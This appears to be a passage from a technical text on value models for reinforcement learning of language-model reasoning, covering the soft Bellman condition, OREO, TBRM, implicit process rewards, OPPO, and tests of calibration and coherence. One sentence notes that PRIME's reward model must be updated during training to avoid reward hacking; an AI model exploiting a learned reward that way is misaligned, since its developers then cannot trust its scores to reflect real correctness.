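The scoring rule can produce this match. A sampled change is usually exactly zero because the continuations from both points all succeed or all fail. If the original response has the same outcome, the reference advantage is also exactly zero. The metric treats zero as a separate sign, so it marks the critic wrong unless the critic predicts exactly 0 or 1. PPO's policy produced more prefixes like these, which lowered its critic's score however accurate the predictions were. The gain is therefore poor evidence that TPPO assigns credit better.

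The loss function and the stability of training probably explain part of the improvement in the policies. An ordinary PPO critic with a sigmoid output and cross-entropy also beat standard PPO, but not TPPO. The cumulative critic trained with squared error deteriorated early and ended well below all the other versions, so the running sum helps only with the right loss. TPPO's policy also had smaller gradients, and its outputs stayed more varied for longer. On AIME problems, TPPO's critic made predictions closer to the sampled success rates at every position tested, which would reduce noise in the updates even if the direction of each change were no better than chance.

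A direct test would take the TPPO critic's prediction one-tenth of the way through each response and use it as the baseline for all later tokens. This would keep the critic's early estimate of how likely the response is to succeed but remove later changes to that estimate. If most of the gain remained, tracking those changes could not be its main cause.

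## Using the policy's own probabilities as values

The critics in the last section learn values alongside the policy, usually in a second network. Under a common training objective that rewards correct answers and penalizes the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model, the best policy's own probabilities determine how the value changes at every token. Researchers use this relation to train on stored solutions, do without a critic, and turn final outcomes into step rewards.

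### A penalty for leaving the reference model

The reference model is usually the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. The policy π maximizes

E[R − β Σ log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))]

Here R is the verifier's reward, π_ref gives the reference model's probabilities, and the sum runs over all tokens in the solution. The log-ratio, averaged over the policy's choices at a prefix, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. β sets how large the penalty is for differing from the reference model.

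The soft value V(s) is the highest expected total, reward minus penalties, that any policy can get from s. Suppose we already know it for every possible next prefix. The best policy at s then maximizes the average of

r + V(s′) − β log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))

Making a token more likely raises its log-ratio and so its penalty. The policy should keep moving probability toward the better tokens until this expression is equal for all of them, because until then it can still gain by moving more. The common level is V(s), which gives the soft Bellman condition:

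β log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = r + V(s′) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the TD error. The ordinary Bellman equation requires TD errors to average zero at each prefix, whereas this condition gives the exact TD error for each token.

We can check it in the A/B tree. Here the reference model is the one that chooses each step half the time and then succeeds 80% or 20% of the time, depending on the step. If p is its chance of success from a prefix, the soft value of that prefix is β log(p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

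| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft value at the question | 0.717 | 0.979 |
| Soft value after A | 0.905 | 0.993 |
| Soft value after B | 0.412 | 0.952 |
| Best policy's probability of A | 0.728 | 0.800 |

At β = 0.5, choosing A changes the value by 0.905 − 0.717 = +0.188, and 0.5 × log(0.728/0.5) is also +0.188. For B, both quantities are −0.305.

Unlike the values in the rest of this subject, soft values belong to the best policy under the penalty rather than the current policy, and they include the penalty. At β = 0.03, a prefix from which the reference model succeeds once in a thousand tries still has a soft value of 0.79, because the penalty is small enough for the best policy to put almost all its probability on the rare success. As β approaches zero, the best policy becomes the reference model restricted to its correct solutions, which is why it picks A 80% of the time in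 the last column, the same as A's share of the successes.

Correct soft values also fail the ordinary Bellman test. At β = 0.5, the average TD error at the question is 0.728 × 0.188 − 0.272 × 0.305 = +0.054, which equals the best policy's penalty there. A developer who checks such a model for coherence has to include the penalty in the test.

The converse also holds. If a policy and a value function satisfy the condition at every prefix and for every token, both are optimal, as Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024) show in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* by extending an earlier proof. The proof starts at the last token, where the reward is known. Because the policy's probabilities must add up to 1, only one value of V(s) satisfies the condition there. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier token in turn.

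A developer can therefore train by minimizing the squared difference between the two sides of the condition. The double-sampling problem doesn't arise, because the log-ratio accounts for the real difference between A and B, and the squared error is zero for both steps when the model is right. This works only because each token leads to a single possible next prefix, so one sample gives V(s′) exactly.

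### OREO: a policy and a value model from stored solutions

OREO (offline reasoning optimization), by Wang, Hao and colleagues, trains a policy and a separate value network together on solutions that a model has already written. Each solution has a reward of 1 or 0.

OREO sums the condition from each prefix to the end of the solution. The later values cancel, so V(s) should equal the outcome minus the penalties on all the remaining tokens. The value network minimizes the squared error against that target, so it trains on final outcomes without bootstrapping, even though the method starts from a Bellman equation. The policy minimizes the same squared error at each prefix, but the gradient passes only through the current token's log-ratio. A token becomes more likely if the outcome minus the penalties exceeds the value network's prediction. This is close to PPO with λ = 1. A further KL term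 stabilizes training.

The training data for a Qwen2.5-Math model with 1.5 billion parameters consisted of ten sampled solutions to every training question in GSM8K and MATH. The baselines used the same kind of data. Rejection sampling trains the model to imitate only the correct solutions. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, and raises the probability of the correct one relative to the incorrect one.

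| Method | Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | Qwen 1.5B, MATH | DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.5 | 47.5 | 82.9 | 46.8 |
| Rejection sampling | 74.9 | 50.3 | 83.6 | 47.2 |
| DPO | 74.4 | 49.2 | 82.4 | 47.2 |
| OREO | 77.3 | 52.5 | 85.9 | 49.2 |

OREO leads rejection sampling by 2.0 to 2.4 points in every column, which suggests that learning from the incorrect solutions helped. On ALFWorld, a text simulator of household tasks, it completed 79.1% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 69.4% for DPO, a lead of 13 tasks out of 134. In familiar rooms, it led rejection sampling by two tasks out of 140.

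It is less clear that the soft Bellman condition is responsible. Direct Q-function optimization (DQO), from the same year, uses almost the same objective. The two objectives coincide if OREO drops its KL term and frozen log-ratios and DQO drops two features of its own. When Wang, Hao and colleagues reimplemented DQO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it scored 75.1% on GSM8K and 49.4% on MATH. Implementation details therefore mattered about as much as the choice between OREO and rejection sampling.

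The value network is also useful after training, when it can guide a beam search. In a test on 500 MATH questions, the policy wrote seven possible next steps for each of seven partial solutions, and the search kept the seven of the resulting 49 that the network scored highest. Accuracy was 17.9% higher on MATH and 11.4% higher on GSM8K, in relative terms, than when the policy wrote only its most likely solution. The search generates far more text than that baseline, and the experiment doesn't compare OREO's network with an ordinary PRM or with a majority vote. The network's scores clearly help identify good steps, but scores from an ordinary critic trained on outcomes might help as much.

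If the condition held exactly, the policy's log-ratios would match the changes in the value network's output. Wang, Hao and colleagues compared them on two examples. At an arithmetic mistake, the value network's output fell from 0.816 to 0.385, while the policy's log-ratios showed a much smaller drop. In a harder example, the value network scored the correct next step higher, but the log-ratios were higher for the wrong one. The researchers suggest that the policy's output layer can't express such distinctions as well as a network that reads the whole step.

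A simpler explanation is that OREO's value network can probably be seen as an outcome-trained critic from a policy that is still far from satisfying the condition. With OREO's β of 0.03, a fall of 0.431 in value corresponds to a log-ratio of −14.4, so the policy would have to make the mistaken step 1.7 million times less likely than the reference model does. One or two passes over the data are unlikely to change the policy that much, with a KL term keeping it close to the reference model. While the log-ratios are still small, the value network's target is nearly the plain outcome, and its output is close to an ordinary success probability for the model that wrote the data. Outputs such as 0.385 fit this explanation, since true soft values would mostly be close to 1 at this β.

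### Reading values from the logits

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, dispense with the value network. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities. Their method, TBRM, treats the logit of token a at prefix s as the action value Q(s, a). The soft value is then

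V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

with the sum over all possible next tokens. The log-probability of a token is Q(s, a) − V(s), which is just the definition of the softmax. One network therefore supplies the policy, the action values and the values. TBRM measures all of them in units of β, so a reward of 1 counts as 1/β.

With the terms on one side, the soft Bellman condition gives a residual for each token:

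eₜ = V(sₜ) + log(π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)) − rₜ/β − V(sₜ₊₁)

Classical Bellman residual minimization squares every residual and adds up the squares. This is hard to use when the only reward comes at the end, because the outcome reaches earlier tokens only gradually, as in one-step TD. TBRM adds up the residuals first and squares the total:

(e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T)² = (V(s₁) + Σ log(π/π_ref) − R/β)²

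Now a single term contains the outcome and every token's probability. The method needs no critic, no clipping and only one solution per question.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on about 17,400 competition problems, with solutions of up to 2,048 tokens. The models' scores are averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before | PPO, 1 solution per question | TBRM, 1 solution | GRPO, 4 solutions | TBRM, 4 solutions |
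|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 23.8 | 32.9 | 33.8 | 34.6 | 35.3 |
| 7 billion parameters | 25.8 | 41.9 | 42.9 | 44.1 | 45.4 |

TBRM leads by about a point in each like-for-like comparison, a gap that repeated runs could easily reverse. Its savings in memory and time are more convincing. With one solution per question on the larger model, TBRM needed a third less GPU memory than PPO and ran 1.3 times as fast. It also ran 3.1 times as fast as GRPO with four solutions per question, though it scored about one point lower.

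But TBRM doesn't give tokens separate credit within a solution. The gradient multiplies every token's contribution by the same number, the total residual. If the outcome is better than V(s₁) plus the accumulated log-ratios imply, every token becomes more likely. V(s₁) acts as a learned estimate of how hard the question is, like the group average in GRPO. Yuan, Chen and colleagues write that the learning procedure itself assigns credit, but this can only happen as it does in GRPO, through many solutions that share some steps and differ in others.

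One variant of OREO applies the policy loss only at the question. This amounts to using TBRM's total residual with a separate value network in place of the logits. The variant did worse than the version that applies the loss at every token, even after Wang, Hao and colleagues retuned the weight of its KL term. They tested it on stored solutions with a small model, so the result may not hold in TBRM's setting.

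TBRM sets β to 0.002, so a correct answer counts as 500 in the loss. For a question the reference model solves half the time, the correct value of the starting state is 499.3, and the ideal policy would make each wrong solution about e⁴⁹⁹ times less likely. Actual training can't come close to this. If rewards are 1 and 0 and the initial logits give V(s₁) = 20, for example, a correct solution has a total residual of −480 and a wrong one has +20. The loss then pushes correct solutions up 24 times as strongly as it pushes wrong ones down, so early training resembles rejection sampling.

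**Data from other policies.** Yuan, Chen and colleagues prove that TBRM converges to a near-optimal policy whatever policy generated the data. The bound on the remaining error grows with a coverage term, which compares how often the trained policy and the data-collecting policy visit each prefix and token. In text, this term can grow exponentially with length, as the correction for Monte Carlo targets does, because each prefix has only one history and comparing visits at the final token therefore means comparing whole solutions. Yuan, Chen and colleagues emphasize that comparing single states avoids this exponential growth, but that advantage applies to tasks such as robot control, where different histories can lead to the same state. The experiments don't test data from other policies, because they sampled new solutions from the current policy at every update.

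All solutions to a question share the same V(s₁). Subtracting the average total residual of the other solutions to that question cancels this term, which removes noise between questions and leaves only differences between solutions. This change had mixed results in small experiments with a Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. With the plain loss, 55% of single attempts were correct, and the model solved 74% of puzzles at least once in 16 attempts. With mostly the group-adjusted loss, these figures were 56% and 78% after 100 updates. After 150 updates, the model solved more puzzles at least once in 16 attempts (84%), but fewer single attempts were correct (46%).

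### What the sum leaves undetermined

In TBRM's total residual, each value after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The loss therefore depends on the policy and on V(s₁), but not on the logits' value at any later prefix.

Adding 5 to every logit at a prefix in the middle of a solution raises V at that prefix by 5 but leaves the policy unchanged, because a shift shared by all tokens doesn't affect the softmax. The residual of the current token rises by 5 and that of the previous token falls by 5, so the total residual stays the same. A model can therefore reach a perfect TBRM loss while its logits give arbitrary values everywhere after the first token. The step-by-step loss, however, rises by 5² + 5² = 50 if both residuals were zero before the shift.

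Pretraining doesn't determine these values either, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the next-token loss unchanged. In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless assume that a pretrained model's logits are soft action values, and they define each token's reward as whatever makes the soft Bellman condition hold for those logits. Under this definition, any logits satisfy the condition, even random ones, so satisfying it doesn't show that the model's values are coherent. The values also cancel out of the reward they finally use.

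Consistent values do exist in a model trained with TBRM, but they have to come from the policy. Start with V(s₁) and add the log-ratio of each token in turn:

U(sₜ) = V(s₁) + log-ratios of the first t − 1 tokens

U is defined to change at each token by that token's log-ratio, so it satisfies the soft Bellman condition at every token before the last. At the last token, the condition requires the total to match the outcome, and TBRM's loss measures the mismatch. If the loss is zero on every possible solution, U and the policy satisfy the condition everywhere, so both are optimal. In the A/B tree at β = 0.5, the rebuilt value after A, converted back from units of β, is 0.717 + 0.188 = 0.905, which matches the table.

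For the policy, then, the sum loses nothing in the ideal case. With a real data set, however, it gives one equation per solution, while the step-by-step loss gives one per token. For guided decoding, U is a better value model than the logits' own values. But U is only as accurate as the log-ratios, and OREO's comparison suggests that these perform much worse than a trained value network.

### Implicit process rewards

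The same algebra can turn outcome labels into step rewards. A developer trains a second copy of the language model, π_φ, as an outcome reward model. Its score for a solution is the sum of β log(π_φ/π_ref) over all tokens, and training raises this score for correct solutions and lowers it for incorrect ones. Each step's reward is the part of the sum that comes from its tokens, so nobody has to label the steps. PRIME, which Ganqu Cui and colleagues proposed in 2025, builds on an earlier method of this kind and uses the rewards in reinforcement learning.

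The running sum up to a prefix is itself a soft value. The average of exp(score/β) over the reference model's completions of that prefix equals the ratio π_φ/π_ref for the prefix alone, because π_φ's probabilities for all possible completions add up to 1. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives the running sum. This holds for any two language models, trained or not. The step scores are therefore perfectly consistent with the model's own score for the complete solution, whether or not that score matches the verifier.

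The form also has no separate starting value, since the sum at the question is always zero. This limits how well the scores work as probabilities on easy questions. Over the reference model's solutions, π_φ/π_ref must average exactly 1. If 90% of those solutions are correct, the average ratio among the correct ones can be at most 1/0.9, or 1.11. With β = 0.05, their average score can't exceed about 0.005. If the scores are read as log-odds, that corresponds to a success probability of about 50.1%, even though these solutions are all correct. OREO and TBRM avoid this limit because V(s₁) can account for the question's difficulty. The limit matters less for comparing steps within one question, which doesn't require a starting value.

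Li and colleagues note that PRIME has to keep updating its reward model during reinforcement learning to avoid reward hacking. We would expect this from the algebra, because the scores stay consistent with each other however the policy changes, but they match the verifier's judgments only on the kinds of solutions the reward model has learned from.

### A running estimate from knowing the answer

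With a very small β, the best policy is the reference model restricted to correct solutions. OPPO, the method of Li and colleagues, estimates the probabilities of such a policy by putting the correct answer in a model's prompt. The model computes the probability of each token in a finished solution twice, with and without the answer in the prompt. Let ρ be the probability with the answer divided by the probability without it. A token that fits the correct answer should have ρ above 1.

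The running estimate begins with the group's success rate. If k of 8 sampled solutions are correct, the starting value is (k + 1)/10. Each token then multiplies the odds of success by ρ:

V(s′) = ρV(s) / (ρV(s) + 1 − V(s))

OPPO limits the logarithm of ρ to between −3 and 3 before the update, so that no single token determines the estimate. It trains no critic and samples no extra solutions. The scoring model can be the policy itself or a larger model, for which Li and colleagues use Qwen3-32B. Each training step takes 35% longer with the policy as the scoring model and 95% longer with Qwen3-32B.

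The log-odds identity behind TPPO implies that the update would be exact if ρ compared a token's probability among successful solutions with its probability among failed ones. OPPO approximates both probabilities. For successful solutions, it uses the probabilities of a model given the answer, but such a model may also assign higher probability to text that merely mentions the right number, even in flawed reasoning. For failed solutions, it uses the model's ordinary probabilities, which mix successes and failures.

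This substitution makes the estimate inconsistent even with a perfect scoring model. At the question in the A/B tree, A has a probability of 0.8 among successful solutions and 0.5 overall, so ρ = 1.6, and for B ρ = 0.4. The update gives 0.62 after A and 0.29 after B, where the true values are 0.8 and 0.2. These estimates average 0.45, but the value at the question is 0.5. When the scorer is exact, the average always drifts downward, because a ρ above 1 raises the value less than a ρ equally far below 1 lowers it. Plain Bayes' rule, V(s′) = ρV(s), would give the true values for this choice of ρ. With an imperfect scorer, though, Bayes' rule could produce values above 1, which the odds formula never does.

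OPPO keeps only the size of each change in its estimate and takes the advantage's sign from the solution's outcome. Li and colleagues chose this because, when the changes were used directly as advantages, tokens that agreed with the answer received positive advantages in failed solutions and reinforced bad reasoning. Without the outcome-based sign, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 49.5% to 43.0%, below GRPO's 46.4%. But this rule also penalizes good steps in failed solutions, and the penalty is larger for steps that helped more. If a solution begins with A and later fails, OPPO turns A's 0.12 increase in the estimate into a penalty of 0.12 before normalizing the advantages.

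Errors in the estimate build up with length because each token adds error to the log-odds. On 200 solutions to MATH-500 problems, Li and colleagues compared the sum of the changes with the outcome minus the starting value. The average gap was only 0.007, but it grew steadily from the shortest quarter of the solutions to the longest, for both correct and incorrect solutions.

A small gap here is not evidence that the intermediate estimates are coherent. Once the outcome replaces the last prediction, any value model's TD errors sum to the outcome minus the starting value. For a correct solution (outcome 1), the predictions 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7 have TD errors that sum to +0.5, as do 0.5, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, or any other predictions that start at 0.5. OPPO's gap can be nonzero because its last estimate comes from the update formula rather than the verifier, but the gap measures only how close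 that estimate is to the outcome. At that point, the scoring model's input contains both the solution's final answer and the correct one.

Li and colleagues also measured accuracy earlier in the solution. With the policy as its own scorer, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome was 0.071 a quarter of the way through and 0.042 at the last token. Always guessing the success rate would score roughly 0.2, so the estimates are informative. Some of their accuracy may come from the starting value, whose success count in training includes the solution being judged. If the evaluation used the same count, the outcome leaked into the estimate before the first token. The figure at the last token is also hard to reconcile with an average gap of 0.007, since squaring errors below 1 makes them smaller. The two measurements used different samples and positions one token apart,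 but that seems too little to explain a sixfold difference.

Policies trained with OPPO did better than those trained with the alternatives. All methods below trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 40,000 problems. SDPO uses the same per-token ratio ρ but keeps no running estimate.

| Benchmark | GRPO | SDPO | OPPO, policy as scorer | OPPO, 32B scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 72.8 | 74.6 | 76.0 | 77.4 |
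| AMC 2023 | 54.0 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 60.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 46.4 | 48.2 | 49.5 | 51.3 |

The version that uses the policy as its own scorer is the fairer test, since a 32-billion-parameter scorer brings in knowledge from a stronger model. It beats SDPO by 1.3 to 2.0 points. Removing the running estimate from OPPO lowered the AIME score by 2.7 points, which also suggests the estimate helps. But the AIME scores are uncertain. In a second evaluation of the same methods, GRPO scored 26.7% and OPPO 31.7%, and Li and colleagues don't explain why these scores differ from the first evaluation's by about 20 points.

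OPPO outperformed the other methods most on long solutions. On MATH-500 answers of more than 1,024 tokens, it was correct 62.8% of the time, compared with 55.2% for SDPO and 52.0% for GRPO, while on the shortest answers all three were within a percentage point of each other. The methods can give answers of different lengths to the same problem, so the groups being compared may contain different problems. The running estimate's final value is also least accurate on long solutions. If the gain there is real, it may come less from tracking the value correctly than from the formula's side effect of giving tokens almost no weight once the estimate has settled near 0 or 1.

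## Checking whether a trained value model is coherent

A low training loss doesn't show that a value model's predictions are consistent or accurate, whichever method trained it. A developer can test for both on new problems by measuring how the predictions change on average over one step, comparing them with sampled success rates at different depths, and checking whether they change when text that shouldn't affect the outcome is inserted.

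These tests need a fixed policy with the same temperature and token limit as in actual use, because both settings affect the true values. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) sampled solutions of up to 16,000 tokens but limited the completions used to measure success rates to 4,096 tokens. An early prefix of a long solution could therefore have a measured success rate near zero only because its completions ran out of tokens.

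### Measuring the Bellman residual

We can estimate the residual at a prefix by sampling several next steps from the policy, averaging the model's predictions after them, and subtracting its current prediction. If a step finishes the solution, the verifier's reward replaces the prediction. For example, if the model predicts 0.60 now and 0.70, 0.50, 0.65, 0.40 and 0.55 after five sampled steps, the average is 0.56 and the estimated residual is −0.04. Its standard error is 0.05, so this could easily be noise. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 140 sampled steps.

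For single tokens, the developer can instead average the predictions after every possible next token, weighting each by the policy's probability of choosing that token. This removes the sampling noise, but leaving out tokens with a combined probability of 0.1% can shift the average by up to 0.001, which matters over long solutions.

The size of individual TD errors is the wrong measure of coherence because even correct values change from one step to the next. A lower average TD error, like the one reported for TDRM, may only mean that the predictions change less.

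Averaging the sizes of estimated residuals has a similar problem, because noise inflates them. With four sampled next steps, even the true values in the A/B tree give a typical estimated residual of 0.15. As with the double-sampling problem in training, the remedy is to use two separate groups of next steps for each prefix. Multiplying the two groups' residual estimates and averaging the products over many prefixes gives the mean squared residual.

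If each prefix has only one recorded next step, the developer can average TD errors over groups of prefixes. The average should be zero for any group defined by information available at the prefix, such as the current prediction or the number of tokens so far. Grouping by the final outcome makes the test invalid, because even perfect predictions rise on average along successful solutions.

TD errors should also be uncorrelated over time. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) describes the equivalent check for forecasts in general, that revisions average zero and are uncorrelated. Suppose a mistake cuts the true value from 0.9 to 0.1, but the model lowers its prediction by 0.008 per token over the next 100 tokens. Each fall then predicts another, so the model is inconsistent at all those prefixes even though it never makes a large jump. Random noise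 in the predictions instead makes consecutive TD errors negatively correlated, because a prediction that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a fall.

### How small residuals build up

Because the TD errors along a solution sum to the outcome minus the first prediction, the undiscounted error at a prefix, e(s) = V(s) − V̂(s), is the expected sum of the residuals ρ from there on:

e(s) = E[ρ(s) + ρ(s′) + ρ(s″) + … up to the end]

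Without discounting, a residual of 0.001 per token can add up to an error of 1.0 over 1,000 tokens, which is the whole range of a probability. For example, a model could predict 0 for a question that the policy always solves, then raise its prediction by 0.001 with each token. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same residuals add up to at most 0.1.

The acceptable residual therefore shrinks with length. With 1,000 tokens left, residuals that all have the same sign must average less than 0.00005 in size to guarantee an error below 0.05. A perfect prediction that starts at 0.5 typically changes by about 0.016 per token over those 1,000 tokens, so measuring the residual at one prefix with a standard error of 0.000025 would take about 400,000 sampled next tokens. Sampling 400 complete solutions of 1,000 tokens each would use about the same number of tokens. It would measure the prefix's success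 rate with a standard error of 0.025, which tests the combined effect of all the later residuals.

Passing a test that compares predictions one token apart is weak evidence that a value model is accurate, but the test is useful for finding where the model is inconsistent. Comparing predictions a whole step or several hundred tokens apart makes accumulated drift easier to see. This is valid because a consistent prediction must equal the average prediction at any later point. Similarly, *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) shows that if a language model's beliefs have the martingale property, the next answer in a sequence and any later answer have the same distribution.

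### Comparing predictions with success rates

The most direct test of accuracy is to let the policy complete a prefix many times and compare the share of correct answers with the prediction. It takes many completions to tell two prefixes apart. With n completions from each and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.25/n + 0.25/n) = √(0.5/n)

A difference of 0.1 between two prefixes equals two standard errors when 200 completions are sampled from each. If each completion has 2,000 tokens, the comparison takes 800,000 tokens. With this sample size, a true difference of 0.1 will pass the two-standard-error threshold only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 390 completions from each prefix. For a difference of 0.01 to equal two standard errors, each prefix requires 20,000 completions.

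Measuring a value model's average error takes far fewer completions than measuring its error at each prefix, because noise cancels across prefixes. One completion from each of 10,000 independent prefixes gives a standard error of at most 0.005. Squared errors, however, need a correction for noise. Even a perfect prediction for a prefix with a 50% success rate has a mean squared error of 0.031 when compared with the average result of eight completions.

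Wang and colleagues used 5.9 million completions for their TPPO tests. Even with 128 completions per prefix, the estimated change in success rate between two prefixes has a standard error of about 0.06 when the success rate is 50%. Noise alone passes their one-standard-error filter about a third of the time.

Absolute error can also favor the wrong model when the success rates are noisy. If a prefix has a true value of 0.05, eight completions all fail 66% of the time. Averaged over all outcomes, predicting 0.05 gives an absolute error of 0.066, while predicting zero gives 0.050. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe, a small network that reads the policy's internal activations (hidden states), on success rates from incorrect but initially recoverable solutions. Its absolute error was larger than that of always predicting zero. The probe may well be inaccurate, but squared error would be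 a fairer test.

*Know What You Don't Know* compares the scores of a process reward model (PRM), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, with success rates from completions by six policies. One of its measures is expected calibration error (ECE), which is the gap between the average prediction and the success rate within each group of similar predictions, averaged across groups in proportion to their size. The table gives the ECE for four of the policies before and after the researchers retrained the PRM's output layer on success rates.

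| Policy | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME 2024–25, before | AIME 2024–25, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Nearly all the error before retraining came from scores that were too high. The PRM's input doesn't identify the policy that will continue the solution, so one score can't be right for both a weak and a strong policy. Retraining helped in every case, but a low ECE doesn't by itself show that a model is useful. Llama-3.2-1B solved only 0.4% of the AIME problems in a single attempt, so always predicting zero would also give an ECE of about 0.004.

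A measure that counts only overestimates has a similar weakness, because a model can eliminate them by always predicting zero. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports much less overestimation with its conservative training method, using 16 completions per prefix on questions about images. That reduction is useful where high scores are risky, but the measure has to accompany the ordinary squared error.

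In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested PPO critics on about 5,000 prefixes from 1,000 mathematics problems. They froze the policy, trained the critics, and compared each prediction with the success rate of 20 completions from that prefix. The baseline was the average reward of 40 solutions to the same question, so it gave every prefix of a question the same value.

| Estimate | Mean absolute error |
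|---|---|
| Average for the question | 0.164 |
| Critic on new data, λ = 0.95 | 0.169 |
| Critic on new data, λ = 1 | 0.161 |
| Critic on its training data, λ = 0.95 | 0.158 |
| Critic on its training data, λ = 1 | 0.152 |

The critics' predictions clustered around each question's average. They had learned how hard each question was but little about how a particular solution was going. Sampling noise adds at most 0.09 to the absolute error, but it doesn't explain the whole result. The same researchers' Numca method, which pools solutions that have produced the same numbers so far, reached an error of 0.136.

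A critic like this is nearly constant within each question, so it can pass the residual test at almost every prefix. Its predictions can also correlate well with success rates across a data set, because questions differ in difficulty. Subtracting each question's average from both the predictions and the success rates before comparing them corrects for these differences.

### Checking calibration by depth

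A prediction of 0.7 should mean a 70% chance of success whether it comes early or late in a solution. Suppose early prefixes with this prediction succeed 55% of the time and late ones 85%. With equal numbers of each, the average is 70%, so the model looks calibrated. Grouping predictions by their depth in the solution as well as their size reveals the error. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that state their confidence at each step, and separates foresight from the effects of depth and task difficulty.

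Depth should be measured by the number of tokens or steps so far, rather than as a percentage of the final length, because the final length depends on what happens later. Suppose that from a certain prefix at token 900, the policy finishes at token 1,000 half the time, and 90% of those answers are correct. The other half of the time it continues to token 4,000, and 50% of those answers are correct. The true value is therefore 0.7. But if the developer tests the value model at 90% of each solution's length, this prefix is included only when the solution is short. The recorded success rate is then 90%, and the correct prediction of 0.7 looks too low.

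New completions sampled from the prefix avoid this problem because they don't depend on how the original solution ended. Li and colleagues report that OPPO's estimates are well calibrated at a quarter, half and three quarters of the solution length. If they compared these estimates with the solutions' own outcomes, this selection could have affected the result.

Wang and colleagues also measured critic error at several positions in responses to test problems. The TPPO critic's error increased towards the end of the response, where prefixes should be easier to judge. A critic that updates too slowly could produce this pattern, since true values move towards 0 or 1 near the end.

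The average prediction can change with depth even when a value model is well calibrated, because easy problems tend to finish early and drop out of the average. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) measured a related effect by making reasoning models stop and answer at regular intervals. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among unfinished solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell by 8.3 points. Accuracy on the solutions still running rose by 8.5 points, but the loss of finished solutions lowered the average by 16.8 points. To test a value model for drift, the developer should follow a fixed set of solutions and replace each solution's prediction with its outcome when it finishes.

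A value model can be well calibrated at the final step and still make large errors. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on final outcomes, and its expected calibration error was 0.014 with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0.024 with an 8-billion-parameter one. They then used sampled completions to split incorrect solutions into those from which the policy could still have recovered at every prefix tested and those that became unrecoverable partway through. True values should be higher for the first group.

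With the larger model, the probe tended to score unrecoverable solutions above recoverable ones, doing so in 76% of random pairs with one of each. It also gave 81% of the unrecoverable solutions a final score of at least 0.5, compared with 47% of the recoverable ones. The labels came from only 8 or 16 completions per prefix, but random noise in them would weaken a correct ranking rather than reverse it. The overall ECE could still be low because most solutions in the calibration data were correct. A developer should therefore also check calibration separately for kinds of solutions that matter, such as those with a known mistake.

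Measures of ranking can't replace these checks. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained value probes on squared TD errors to encourage consistency between steps. Probes using fewer than 1% of the hidden-state coordinates predicted success from the question about as well as probes using all of them, as measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so this result doesn't show whether the values are consistent between steps.

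AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether training made them consistent. Squaring every prediction leaves the AUC unchanged, but in the A/B tree it turns the true values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.25, 0.64 and 0.04. The next predictions then average 0.34 while the prediction at the question is 0.25, so the residual there is +0.09.

A Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, also needs a baseline. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports scores for a hidden-state probe that range from 0.157 with Qwen3-1.7B to 0.121 with Qwen3-14B. If outcomes are either right or wrong, always predicting the average success rate scores 0.16 when 80% of answers are correct and 0.12 when 86% are. The larger model's better score could therefore come from a higher success rate instead of a better probe.

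### Inserting steps that should change nothing

A value model may respond to the style of the reasoning instead of its content. Subhnil and colleagues predicted correctness from eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model checked or revised its work. Across the two Qwen3 models, these features reached an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78, close to the hidden-state probe's 0.81.

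A developer can test a value model's coherence by inserting text that adds no information, such as a restatement of the last equation, a neutral phrase or a blank line, and recording how much the prediction changes. The test should use several wordings and measure both the average change and the typical size of a change, since increases and decreases can cancel in the average. If harmless edits typically change the prediction by 0.1, differences of that size between reasoning steps mean little.

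The inserted text might also change the policy's behavior, and with it the true value. To check, the developer should sample completions with and without the insertion and pool the results over many prefixes. A large change in the prediction is an error only if the success rate doesn't change to match. This tests the model's accuracy, not whether it satisfies the Bellman equation, because the developer chose the inserted step and the equation constrains the average over steps the policy would choose.

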